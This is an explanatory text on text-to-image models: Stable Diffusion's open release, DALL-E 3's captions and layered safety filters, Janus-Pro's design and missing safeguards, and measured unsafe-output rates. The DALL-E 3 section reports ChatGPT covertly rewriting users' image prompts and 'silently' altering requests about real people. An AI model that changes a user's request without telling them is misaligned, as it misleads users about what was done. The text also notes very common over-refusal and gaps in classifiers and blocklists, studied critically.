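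Scrutiny can expose a flaw in an open model, but it can't ensure that every user gets the fix, a limit its defenders tend to overlook. A company can fix a hosted model for everyone the same day, but with an open model it can only publish a better version, and people may keep using the old one. Version 2 of Stable Diffusion had less nudity than version 1, so people who wanted nudity had no reason to switch.

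Private use is the other strong argument. Someone who runs a model at home sends no prompts to a company, which matters to a business with unreleased designs or a patient illustrating an illness. The user also chooses the rules. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different rules, and a hosted service usually has one policy for all its customers. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion refused far fewer harmless requests than DALL-E 3 did, a difference that can decide whether the tool is usable for an artist who paints nudes or a historian who illustrates massacres.

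The model can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as someone whose face appears in a fake nude. They gain little from the artist's freedom, and there is no operator they can ask to stop. How much this harm weighs against publishing a model depends on what else is available. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally good one is already free to download, which has been roughly true since Qwen-Image was released. This argument for publishing would have been much weaker in 2022, when Stable Diffusion was among the first capable generators that anyone could download.

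Developers can also release a model in stages. Stability AI's child-safety principles include "phased deployment when risks are unknown", which means watching for abuse in the early stages before a broad launch. A developer could offer a new model as a hosted service for some months, see what people try to do with it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights, since it cannot recall them once they are public.

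## DALL-E 3: better captions and a filtered service

OpenAI never published the weights of DALL-E 3. From its release in 2023 until OpenAI withdrew it in 2026, people could use the model only through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API or a partner such as Microsoft, so these companies could check every request and every picture.

### Better captions

Image generators of the time often ignored words in the prompt or confused their meaning. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, attributed this to poor training captions. A generator learns what words mean from pairs of pictures and captions, and most captions on the web describe their pictures poorly. They tend to name the main subject and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and colours of the objects, and any text in the picture. Some barely relate to the picture, such as the caption "now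 at victorian plumbing.co.uk" for a photograph of a bathtub.

OpenAI trained another model, a captioner, to write better ones. A captioner is a language model that also receives a picture, in this case as an embedding from CLIP. In slightly simplified form, training maximises

L(t, i) = Σ_j log P(t_j | t_(j−k), …, t_(j−1), F(i))

where t_j is the j-th token of the caption, the tokens before it are its context, and F(i) is the embedding of picture i. The first version left out the same details as the captions it had learned from. Betker and colleagues therefore trained it further on small sets of captions in the style they wanted. One set produced a captioner that describes only the main subject ("a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor"). The other produced one that also covers the background, colours, style and any visible text. Its caption for the bathtub runs to five sentences and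 mentions three pendant lamps and a potted plant. OpenAI then ran both captioners over every picture in its training set.

Synthetic captions are risky because a generator picks up any regularity in its training text. If every caption began with "a" and ended with a full stop, a prompt in another style might work badly. Betker and colleagues therefore kept some human captions. Each time an image came up in training, they used its synthetic caption with a fixed probability and its human caption otherwise.

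To find the best mixture of human and synthetic captions, OpenAI trained otherwise identical diffusion models, each on about a billion images counting repeats, and generated 50,000 images with each. It scored them by the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of image and caption, multiplied by 100. Models trained on 95% synthetic captions, short or long, scored slightly higher than a model trained only on human captions when the test prompts were human captions, and their lead was much larger when the prompts were long synthetic captions. The small lead is more convincing because the long test captions came from the same captioner as the synthetic training captions.

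The team also compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long synthetic captions. They dropped the 65% model halfway through training because it was so far behind. Among the others, more synthetic captions always gave a higher score, although less than one point separated 80% from 95%. The team did not test 100%, so the argument about regularities is the only support for keeping 5% human captions. DALL-E 3 used the 95% mixture. It also had several other improvements over DALL-E 2, so Betker and colleagues warn against crediting its whole advantage to the captions.

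The generator also inherited the captioner's faults. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were in an image, and DALL-E 3 struggled with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also gave plants and birds made-up species names, and DALL-E 3 did not reliably draw a particular species.

### Why the model needed long prompts

A model trained almost entirely on long descriptions works best with long descriptions, but most people type only a few words. Betker and colleagues therefore used the language model GPT-4 to expand the prompt. "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a paragraph about a large bird swooping over a sunlit field towards a scarecrow in tattered clothes that seems to tremble. The expansion adds detail and makes clear that the bird is scaring the scarecrow, which a small text encoder may get wrong.

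On a standard set of difficult prompts, an AI model rated 70.4% of DALL-E 3's images as correct, and 81.0% when the prompts were expanded. DALL-E 2 and a version of Stable Diffusion gained only three or four percentage points from expanded prompts, as one would expect if DALL-E 3's training had made it depend on detailed prompts. ChatGPT expanded users' prompts automatically.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

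Betker and colleagues state that they do not cover DALL-E 3's training or implementation, and their appendices give only an outline. A text encoder called T5 XXL passes the prompt to a U-Net, which denoises latents. The latents come from the autoencoder that Rombach and colleagues built for latent diffusion, so OpenAI's closed model shared a component with Stable Diffusion. OpenAI replaced the autoencoder's decoder with its own small diffusion model, which needs two denoising steps and draws faces and lettering better.

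The outline leaves out the number of parameters, the size of the training set, the computing power used and most of the "other improvements". OpenAI described the source of its training images only as a mix of publicly available and licensed material.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a filter on the training data and five safeguards around the finished model. The data filter removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols. It extended the method used for DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had explained in an earlier post. For each category, staff started with a few hundred examples and counterexamples, trained a classifier, and had people label pictures it was likely to get wrong. They set the threshold to remove too much rather than too little, because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. Later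 difficulties with erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion support that choice.

The DALL-E 2 filters removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless, and they removed more pictures of women than of men. In the remaining captions the word "woman" was 14% rarer and "man" 6% rarer. A test model trained on filtered data drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training:

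weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A classifier estimates whether a picture comes from the dataset before or after filtering. If it gives a probability of 0.8 for the unfiltered set, filtering has made pictures of that kind four times rarer, so the picture gets a weight of 4. With these weights, the change in frequency for both words shrank to about 1%.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful pictures. This kept more pictures of women, but an early version of the model could still produce nudity. The filters also did not address pictures of public figures.

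### Checks on the request

ChatGPT could refuse to write an image prompt, so it could catch requests that contained no forbidden word. OpenAI used this safeguard against pictures of public figures and imitations of living artists, among other things. It did not cover developers who used the programming interface, because their requests did not go through ChatGPT. This may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues later measured a higher rate of unsafe outputs through that interface.

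Prompt classifiers, such as OpenAI's existing moderation tool for text, then checked the messages between the user and ChatGPT and blocked those that broke the usage policy. These classifiers miss harmlessly worded requests that lead to harmful images. OpenAI reports that its testers found many such prompts, and concludes that checking text is not enough. Some users could get unsuitable images without intending to. For example, when asked for a person enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park, the early version could produce a muscular, almost naked man.

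Blocklists contain forbidden terms, including the names of public figures and living artists. They take little compute and are predictable, but they miss people who are not on the list and descriptions that omit the name. The early version sometimes drew real celebrities for prompts as vague as "a famous pop-star".

ChatGPT's prompt rewriting, which added detail, also served as the next safeguard. It removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. A request for the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became a request for "a professional basketball player as a jockey". The user still got a picture, which is often better than a refusal. However, the replacement can still hint strongly at the original person, as when Nelson Mandela became a "well-respected elderly black politician".

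OpenAI also used prompt rewriting to vary the people in the pictures, since DALL-E 3 by default produced mostly white, young women. ChatGPT added ethnicity and gender where the user had given none, and sometimes it added too much. To a prompt about tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. OpenAI scored several rewriting methods on a scale that is only meaningful for comparing them. The version it released, which relied on better instructions to ChatGPT, scored 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI left it out because of the delay and complexity.

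### Checks on the picture

An output classifier checked every finished picture for nudity or sexual content, which OpenAI calls "racy" content. Like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, it started from a CLIP embedding, but it then passed the embedding to a small network trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable pictures.

Good training examples were hard to get. OpenAI first labelled each picture according to whether its prompt looked unsafe, but unsafe prompts often gave safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier less reliable. It corrected these with an image-checking service from Microsoft. Pictures with only a small offensive area were another problem. OpenAI pasted pieces of racy pictures into harmless ones, covering 20% of the area, and made a matching set with harmless pieces so that the classifier could not just learn to detect pasting. Finally, it ran the classifier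 on three sections of each picture and used the highest score.

| Test | First version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racy pictures caught, general test set | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Harmless pictures wrongly flagged, same set | 22.3% | 10.4% |
| Racy pictures caught, early-trial set | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Racy pictures caught, 64 hard cases | 1.6% | 78.1% |

The final version of the classifier caught 50 of the 64 hard cases, up from 1. But it still missed about one in eight of the racy pictures in the general set and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones. A separate classifier checked for public figures.

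When the racy-content classifier flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again, using the same classifier to steer each denoising step away from racy content. This is classifier guidance, an older method that classifier-free guidance had largely replaced. It suits cases where the picture is borderline and the user did not request racy content.

OpenAI also tested an internal tool for recognising DALL-E 3's pictures after release. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, the tool was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. The company cautioned that a positive result means only that DALL-E probably made the picture.

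### What the measurements show

In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, fewer than 2.6% of the pictures (about 3,500) showed public figures. OpenAI then added safeguards and ran two tests. In the first, it used GPT-4 to write 500 prompts for pictures of public figures, then used a face detector, GPT-4 and human reviewers to check the results for real people. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's.

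The early rate is low given that every prompt asked for a public figure, presumably because the early version already had some safeguards. The test therefore measures the effect of the safeguards added later. Finding no failures in 500 attempts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, which matters for a service with millions of users.

The other test used 500 prompts from the early trial that OpenAI had found likely to produce images of public figures. These were less explicit than GPT-4's prompts because they reflected ordinary use.

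| Result at launch | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image system refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Picture with a public figure | 0.7% |

The image system refused 44% of the prompts that ChatGPT had let through, so the later checks accounted for a large share of the refusals. Overall, the service refused almost 63% of the prompts. OpenAI does not report how many of those refusals were necessary, and the system card contains no test of over-refusal, which Cheng and colleagues later found to be very common in ChatGPT.

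According to the card, the rate of unrequested sexual images "dropped to 0.7%" in the launch version, measured on harmless prompts chosen because they tended to cause the problem. OpenAI published no rate for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

DALL-E 3 could still produce deceptive pictures. Testers obtained realistic pictures of invented events, including political ones, and pictures of recognisable public figures from prompts that did not name them.

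### Changing the request without telling the user

The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called the rewriting "a stealth moderation system", and the instructions ChatGPT reportedly received support this description. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed a text that was identical across accounts, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. It told ChatGPT to describe every part of the picture in detail and, even if the user had asked for no changes, to "silently modify" descriptions of real people.

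Many complaints were about quality. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported asking for an "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" and getting a picture based on a paragraph about pollen, petals and a soft blue sky. The user objected that a simpler picture can be better. Another asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewritten prompt described an emblem of "openness and artificial intelligence", and the result was a green coin with a dollar sign.

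An OpenAI employee who worked on DALL-E 3 answered that the model had learned from very detailed prompts, even for simple pictures, and performed best with them. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the same discussion, also cited safety. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which documents the model on the company's cloud service, gives both reasons and adds that customers could not turn off the rewriting.

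Users could see the rewritten prompt if they knew where to look. Willison noted in 2023 that ChatGPT users could see it by clicking on the picture, and the API returned it along with the image. OpenAI had also described the removal of names in its system card, where it conceded that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases of its own. Users who didn't know about the rewriting might well have concluded that the model was bad at faces when they asked for a named politician and got a picture of someone else.

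Automatic prompt rewriting helps users who have only a vague idea of the picture they want, but hinders those who have an exact one in mind. In the experiment behind *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 1,893 people each had ten attempts to reproduce a given picture, using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting. An early version of the study found that rewriting wiped out nearly 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*. Betker and colleagues did measure a gain, but their AI judge was instructed to ignore extra objects, which are mistakes when the goal is to reproduce a particular picture.

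The quality argument therefore justifies expanding prompts by default, but not making the expansion compulsory or replacing names without telling the user. With a notice, some people might have found it easier to work around the rule, but everyone else would have known why the picture was wrong. OpenAI could have let users turn off the added detail and still removed the names.

### Withdrawal

DALL-E 3 is no longer available. On 25 March 2025 OpenAI switched ChatGPT's image tool to GPT-4o, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's image generation capabilities* (2025) reported, and kept DALL-E only as a separate option in ChatGPT called the "DALL·E GPT". Microsoft retired the model from its cloud service on 4 March 2026. OpenAI removed it from the programming interface on 12 May 2026, after six months' notice, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The last remaining option was the DALL·E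 GPT, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* scheduled for retirement on 30 August 2026, directing users to ChatGPT Images.

The replacements have been short-lived too. OpenAI first suggested that developers use both gpt-image-1 and a smaller version of it, as well as gpt-image-2. It scheduled gpt-image-1 to shut down in October 2026 and gpt-image-2 in February 2027, and now recommends GPT-Image-2.6, released on 4 November 2026.

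Because OpenAI never published the weights, withdrawing the model also ended outside research on it. Nobody outside OpenAI can now check the figures in the DALL-E 3 system card, while anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can still repeat the tests from 2022.

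## Janus-Pro-7B: one model that reads and draws images

DeepSeek published the weights of Janus-Pro-7B on 27 January 2025, along with a smaller version, Janus-Pro-1B. Anyone can download and run the models, as with Stable Diffusion, but unlike Stable Diffusion, Janus-Pro also answers questions about pictures. A user can show it a photograph of a cake and ask which cartoon characters are on it, or ask it to draw a cake. The design comes from an earlier model with 1.3 billion parameters, which Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Janus* (2024) and named after the two-faced Roman god.

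### Why Janus has two image encoders

Wu and colleagues argue that one numerical description of a picture cannot work well for both reading and drawing. Answering a question about a photograph of a dog requires information such as the breed and what the dog is doing, but not the exact texture of its fur. Drawing a dog requires getting the fur right as well, and every patch of the picture has to fit the patches around it. Earlier unified models, such as Chameleon, used a single encoder for both tasks and were much worse at reading pictures than models built only for reading.

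Janus therefore has two encoders. It uses SigLIP to read images. Like CLIP, SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so its output represents what a picture shows. Janus uses LlamaGen's codebook encoder to draw images. That encoder learned to compress pictures so that a decoder can rebuild them.

To test the idea, Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the model with different encoders and tasks. The reading score below is out of 100 and comes from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The drawing score is a Fréchet distance, so lower is better.

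| Encoders | Tasks in training | Reading | Drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codebook encoder for everything | Both | 35.0 | 8.72 |
| Improved codebook encoder for everything | Both | 52.7 | 7.11 |
| Improved codebook encoder | Reading only | 62.1 | – |
| SigLIP for reading, codebook encoder for drawing (Janus) | Both | 69.4 | 8.53 |
| SigLIP | Reading only | 70.6 | – |
| Codebook encoder | Drawing only | – | 8.92 |

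An ordinary codebook encoder learns to reproduce pixels, and its tokens worked poorly for answering questions. Training the encoder to imitate SigLIP as well raised the reading score from 35.0 to 52.7. A model with this improved encoder scored 62.1 when trained only to read, so training it to draw as well lowered the score by 9.4 points. With two separate encoders, the drop was only 1.2 points.

This is good evidence that separate encoders help a model read images, but they did not help it draw, and the best drawing result came from the improved shared encoder. Wu and colleagues suggest that tokens may be easier for a language model to predict when they carry more meaning, or that the shared encoder may have done better because it was larger. If the first explanation is right, reading and drawing conflict less than implied by the argument for Janus, since some of what helps a model read would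 also help it draw.

### How a picture enters and leaves the model

Janus-Pro has the same architecture as Janus. To read a picture, the program resizes it until its longer side is 384 pixels and pads it with grey to make a square. The SigLIP encoder converts each patch of 16 × 16 pixels into a list of numbers. A small two-layer network, called an adaptor, then converts each list into the form the transformer uses for words, which in the 7B model is a list of 4,096 numbers. The transformer receives these lists together with the question and writes its answer one text token at a time.

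When the model draws, the transformer receives the prompt and a marker for the start of a picture. A language model normally ends in a prediction head, a layer that scores every text token in the vocabulary. Janus-Pro has a second head that scores the 16,384 image tokens. The program picks an image token at random, favoring those with higher scores, and looks up its entry in the codebook. A second adaptor converts the entry and feeds it back into the transformer, which predicts the next token. After the last token is picked, LlamaGen's decoder turns the tokens into pixels. The codebook encoder is used only during training, when it turns example pictures into the tokens that the model learns to predict.

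Classifier-free guidance adjusts the score of every image token:

l = l_u + 5 · (l_c − l_u)

where l_c is the score with the prompt and l_u the score without it. Suppose two tokens both score 1.5 without the prompt, and the prompt raises the first to 2.0. Without guidance the first token would be e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as likely as the second. With guidance its score becomes 1.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.0, which makes it about 12 times as likely.

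A picture is only 24 × 24 = 576 tokens of 14 bits each, or 1,008 bytes. Each token replaces a patch's 768 bytes of colour values with less than two bytes. This loses little detail in a large area of sky but a lot in a small face. A face of 48 × 48 pixels covers nine patches, so the model has nine tokens, or 126 bits, to describe it. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion would describe the same area with 36 latent cells of four decimal numbers each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small faces can lack detail, and they blame both the low resolution and the information lost in the codebook.

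The low resolution also limits reading. Shrinking a scanned A4 page to 384 pixels leaves a 3-millimetre letter about 4 pixels high, so the model reads small print poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest a higher resolution as a remedy, but in this design, doubling the length of each side would require 2,304 tokens per picture. Drawing would take four times as many steps, and one picture would fill more than half of the 4,096 positions that the transformer can handle at once.

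### Three stages of training

Both models learn by predicting the next token. For each token x_i, training reduces

−log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

which is small when the model gave the correct token a high probability. A model that guesses blindly among 16,384 image tokens has a loss of 9.7 per token, and one that gives the correct token a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. In drawing examples only the image tokens count towards the loss, and in reading examples only the text.

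Training has three stages, each of which changes a different set of the model's parts. The last column gives the proportions of reading, text-only and drawing examples.

| Stage | Parts that learn | Frozen parts | Steps | Reading : text : drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Adaptors, image head | Both encoders, language model | Janus 10,000; Janus-Pro-7B 20,000 | Janus 1:0:1; Janus-Pro 1:0:3 |
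| 2 | Adaptors, image head, language model | Both encoders | Janus 180,000; Janus-Pro-7B 270,000 | 2:3:5 in both |
| 3 | Everything except the codebook encoder | Codebook encoder | Janus 24,000; Janus-Pro-7B 40,000 | Janus 7:3:10; Janus-Pro 5:1:4 |

The first stage connects the new parts to the language model, which until then has been trained only on text. The second trains the model to read and draw images together, and the third trains it on instructions and conversations. The codebook encoder stays frozen throughout, presumably because changing it would change the meaning of the tokens the model has learned to predict.

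Chen and colleagues changed the first two stages because much of Janus's second stage had been wasted. Two thirds of the drawing steps in that stage used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, with only the category name as the prompt. This was meant to teach the model how neighbouring patches fit together before it dealt with full descriptions. They found that it could learn this in the first stage, while the language model was still frozen. They doubled the length of that stage and used the second entirely for pictures with ordinary, detailed descriptions. In the third stage they reduced the share of drawing examples from 50% to 40% and raised the share of reading examples from 35% to 50%. The model got better at reading and, by their account, still drew well.

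The training data changed more than the training procedure. Janus had often produced ugly or unstable pictures, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the real photographs and captions it was trained on. For Janus-Pro they added about 72 million synthetic pictures, which made up half of the drawing data in the second stage. They do not name the generator that made these pictures, but the prompts came from public collections, such as one of prompts that users had written for the commercial generator Midjourney. The model learned faster with the synthetic pictures and drew more attractive and consistent images. Chen and colleagues also added about 90 million reading examples, including tables, charts and documents.

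Training the 7B model took about 14 days on 256 Nvidia A100 processors, spread across 32 machines. This comes to about 86,000 processor-hours, four times as many as Janus needed. The total excludes the earlier training of the language model and both encoders.

Wu and colleagues trained Janus to draw from English prompts only and were surprised that it could also draw from prompts in other languages, an ability that came from its language model. A prompt filter for such a model therefore needs to work in every language the language model supports.

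### Safeguards in the release

Chen and colleagues do not discuss safety, and the release contains almost nothing at the six points where a safeguard could act.

The two papers describe filtering the drawing data only for quality. For two of the image collections behind Janus, Wu and colleagues kept the 20% of pictures that were large enough and scored well for beauty, a filter that does not remove nudity. DeepSeek also used several million pictures of its own. It may have screened those or bought them from someone who had, but it has published nothing about this.

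Chen and colleagues also do not mention any safety alignment. According to DeepSeek's model card, Janus-Pro was built from the "base" version of the company's language model, which had not been trained as a chatbot. Janus-Pro therefore did not inherit a chatbot's tendency to refuse requests, and it would have had to learn to refuse in its own third stage of training. The descriptions of that stage mention conversations, memes and instructions but no examples of refusal.

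The sample code in DeepSeek's *Janus-Series*, the guide that accompanies the models, takes a prompt, generates 16 pictures and saves them to disk, with no prompt filter, output filter or watermark. It uses the image head for exactly 576 tokens, so the model cannot answer in words, and even a version trained to refuse would have to draw something. Because a unified model can also interpret text and images, an application could use the same model to check whether a request is acceptable before drawing it, or to identify what the finished picture depicts.

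That leaves the licence, which DeepSeek (2023) wrote for its models more than a year earlier. It forbids military use, harming minors, harassment and the unauthorised use of personal information. It also forbids spreading "verifiably false information" to harm others, which would cover a fake picture of a politician's arrest if the maker wanted to damage the politician. The licence is vaguer about sexual content than Stability AI's policy. It has no general ban and excludes only "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", so what a user may generate depends on local law.

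Anyone who passes the model on or offers it as a service must impose the same restrictions on their users, and users are accountable for what they generate. DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to restrict a copy on somebody's own computer. The copyright permission is also irrevocable, as long as the user keeps to the terms.

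Some users may not have known about these restrictions. About two months after the release, the model's download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, DeepSeek's *Janus-Pro-7B*, carried the label "mit". The MIT licence is short and permissive, with no rules about use, and DeepSeek applied it only to the code. A user pointed out the mistake and offered a correction in a discussion on the site, *Update license metadata to reflect DeepSeek license*. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek Janus-Pro*, had described the model's licence as "not fully open source" on the day of the release. The download page also shows the word "Safe" beside each file, but this refers to a scan for malicious software, not to the pictures.

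DeepSeek does not appear to have released a successor that can generate images. It previewed its V4 language model on 24 April 2026, as Muller (2026) reported in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*. In August it added an experimental version that accepts images, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026), but that version cannot generate them, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 noted in *1分钱9张图！DeepSeek视觉模型连夜实测* (2026). People who want to generate images with a DeepSeek model therefore still use the weights from January 2025.

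### A comparison with Stable Diffusion

In March 2025, Ying, Zheng and colleagues in China and Singapore measured some of those faults in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. They gave the same 671 prompts to Janus-Pro-7B and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The prompts were drawn at random from I2P, a set of real users' prompts collected by Schramowski's team, with 100 from each of its seven categories except hate, which had 71. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, another AI model that can read images, classified each picture as safe or unsafe, and people checked a sample.

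The paper gives an overall unsafe-output rate for each model and exact figures for two categories. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

| Prompts | Janus-Pro-7B | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 671 | 43.7% | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Sexual content (100) | 74% | 47% | 4.1 |
| Illegal activity (100) | 61% | 39% | 3.2 |

A standard error indicates how much a gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the test with new prompts. For two rates p_1 and p_2, each measured on n separate prompts, it is

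√( p_1(1 − p_1)/n + p_2(1 − p_2)/n )

For the overall rates, the standard error of the difference is √(0.437 × 0.563/671 + 0.399 × 0.601/671) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The gap of 3.8 points is 1.4 times the standard error. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large in about one test out of six, so the overall rates are weak evidence that Janus-Pro is the less safe of the two.

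A gap as large as the one on sexual content would occur by chance alone in only about one in 20,000 tests. For illegal activity, the figure is about one in 700. That result remains convincing even though the researchers tested seven categories, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance.

The formula assumes the two sets of results are independent, but they are not, because both models received the same prompts. Some prompts probably lead any generator to produce an unsafe picture, and this agreement between the models makes the true standard error smaller than the formula gives. If the correlation between their results were about 0.5, the overall gap would reach 2 standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. The paper does not include the results for each prompt, which are needed to calculate the correlation.

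Janus-Pro and Stable Diffusion had similar overall rates of unsafe images but different weaknesses. Both had a rate of about 50% on violence, while Stable Diffusion did slightly worse on hate, harassment, shocking images and self-harm. We can estimate the size of that difference from the overall rates. Out of 671 pictures each, Janus-Pro produced about 293 unsafe ones and Stable Diffusion about 268. Excluding sexual content, illegal activity and violence leaves roughly 108 and 132 unsafe pictures from the remaining 371 prompts, or 29% and 36%. Janus-Pro was therefore 6 or 7 points better in those four categories combined, a gap of nearly 2 standard errors.

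Ying and colleagues also report, from a manual check, that Janus-Pro does not refuse to draw fake news, such as Donald Trump being arrested and imprisoned. They give no count of such pictures, no result for Stable Diffusion and no assessment of how convincing the pictures were. Janus-Pro draws at 384 × 384 pixels and has trouble with small faces, so a crowded arrest scene would probably look less real than one from a sharper generator.

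The exact rates are uncertain because the test defines unsafe broadly, as "inappropriate content, prohibited elements, or sensitive information", and the paper does not report how often the human checkers agreed with the AI judge. Schramowski's team found 39% of pictures inappropriate for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which learned from unfiltered data. It seems unlikely that version 3.5, which learned from filtered data, is no safer than version 1.4, so the new judge was probably stricter. But a strict judge affects both models and would not by itself create a gap of 27 points.

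Stable Diffusion's safety checker looks mainly for sexual content, and Ying and colleagues do not mention whether they ran the model with it. If they did, part of the gap on sexual content comes from an add-on that would work equally well on Janus-Pro's pictures.

A model can also be rated safe because it draws poorly. Ying and colleagues found a similar problem with DeepSeek-VL2, which reads pictures but does not draw them. It often answered harmful requests with meaningless strings of words, which the AI judge counted as safe. If Janus-Pro's blurrier pictures failed to show wounds clearly, they may also have been judged safe. That would explain its better results on self-harm and shocking images.

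### What could explain the difference

Janus-Pro's architecture may have contributed to these results by helping the model follow prompts closely, including harmful ones. Janus-Pro scores above both DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match their prompts. A more general effect of the architecture is less plausible. Predicting tokens in order could make a model more likely to draw unsafe things, or learning to read images could help it grasp what a suggestive prompt implies, but a general weakness of this kind should show up in most categories, and Janus-Pro did worse in only two.

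Training data is a more plausible explanation for the largest gap. Stability AI removed sexual content from the data for Stable Diffusion 3, whereas the papers on Janus and Janus-Pro mention no such step. The 72 million synthetic images used to train Janus-Pro may have widened or narrowed the gap, depending on which generator produced them and whether it had filters. The prompts for these images resemble those in I2P because ordinary users of image generators wrote both, so Janus-Pro may have trained on many requests of this kind. However, filtering sexual content does not explain the gap on illegal activity.

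The third possible explanation is missing safety alignment. DeepSeek knew how to train a model to refuse. In the same study, its chatbot DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to between 4.5% and 21.1% of direct questions, depending on the category and language. These rates come from different prompts and cannot be compared with the 43.7%, but they show that the company's chatbots had some protection. But a lack of refusals cannot explain why Janus-Pro did worse than Stable Diffusion, because Stable Diffusion cannot refuse either. Stability AI did fine-tune its models for safety before release, which could have lowered their rates on sexual content and perhaps on illegal activity.

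The test cannot separate these causes because the two models differ in all of them, as well as in resolution and in how they process the prompt. Based on the published evidence, unfiltered data is the most likely explanation for the sexual content, but the gap on illegal activity has no good explanation yet.

A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could train the same design twice, with and without explicit pictures, to find out whether filtering matters. To find out whether learning to read images makes a model's drawings less safe, they would need two models trained on the same drawing data, with only one also trained to read. Wu and colleagues trained such a pair to compare encoders. They measured the quality of the pictures but not their safety, which they could have measured by running the I2P prompts through both models.

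## Other ways to build a unified model

Janus-Pro reads images through a separate encoder and draws them one token at a time, but other developers have combined reading and drawing differently. Zhao and colleagues sort unified models into autoregressive models, diffusion models and hybrids of the two. The hybrids can be split again into those that keep both abilities inside one transformer and those that connect a language model to a separate image generator, which makes four designs. The request "Draw a birthday cake with 7 − 4 candles" helps to compare them, because the model has to work out that the answer is three and then draw three candles.

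### One vocabulary for text and pictures

Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, and Emu3, from later that year, treat pieces of a picture as extra words. *Emu3* (2024) describes a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 184,622 tokens, of which 32,768 stand for patches of a picture. The model trains on documents that contain a caption, the picture's resolution in plain text, and then the picture's tokens. In some documents the caption comes last, which teaches the model to read pictures. It is trained only to predict the next token. Errors on image tokens count half as much as errors on text tokens, because a picture has far more tokens than its caption and would otherwise dominate the training.

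Given the request for a cake, Emu3 generates 4,096 image tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns them into 512 × 512 pixels. Each token covers 8 × 8 pixels and takes 15 bits. A face of 48 × 48 pixels therefore takes 36 tokens, or 540 bits, about four times as many bits as in Janus-Pro. The extra detail makes drawing slower, because Emu3 needs 4,096 steps per image and Janus-Pro needs 576.

Using the same tokens to read images as to generate them makes a model less accurate at understanding images, as it did in the tests behind Janus. On MMBench, Chameleon scores 35.7 and Emu3 58.5, compared with 79.2 for Janus-Pro-7B. In principle, a model can edit an uploaded picture by taking its tokens and writing new ones. But it has to regenerate every patch, including those that should stay the same, and the codebook loses some detail each time.

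### Two losses in one transformer

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, kept the single transformer but dropped the codebook for pictures. Their model handles a picture as latents, the lists of decimal numbers that Stable Diffusion also uses, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_text + λ · L_diffusion

L_text is the next-token loss on text, and L_diffusion is the squared error in predicting the noise in a picture. The two losses are on different scales, so λ weights the diffusion loss. Zhou and colleagues chose λ = 5 after preliminary trials. For example, with a text loss of 2.0 and a diffusion loss of 0.1, the total is 2.0 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5.

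The two kinds of data also need different attention patterns. A language model lets each word draw only on earlier words, because the later ones do not exist yet when it writes. In diffusion, all the patches of a picture exist from the start, as noise, and each should be able to take account of the others. Transfusion therefore lets position i use information from position j if

j ≤ i, or i and j belong to the same picture.

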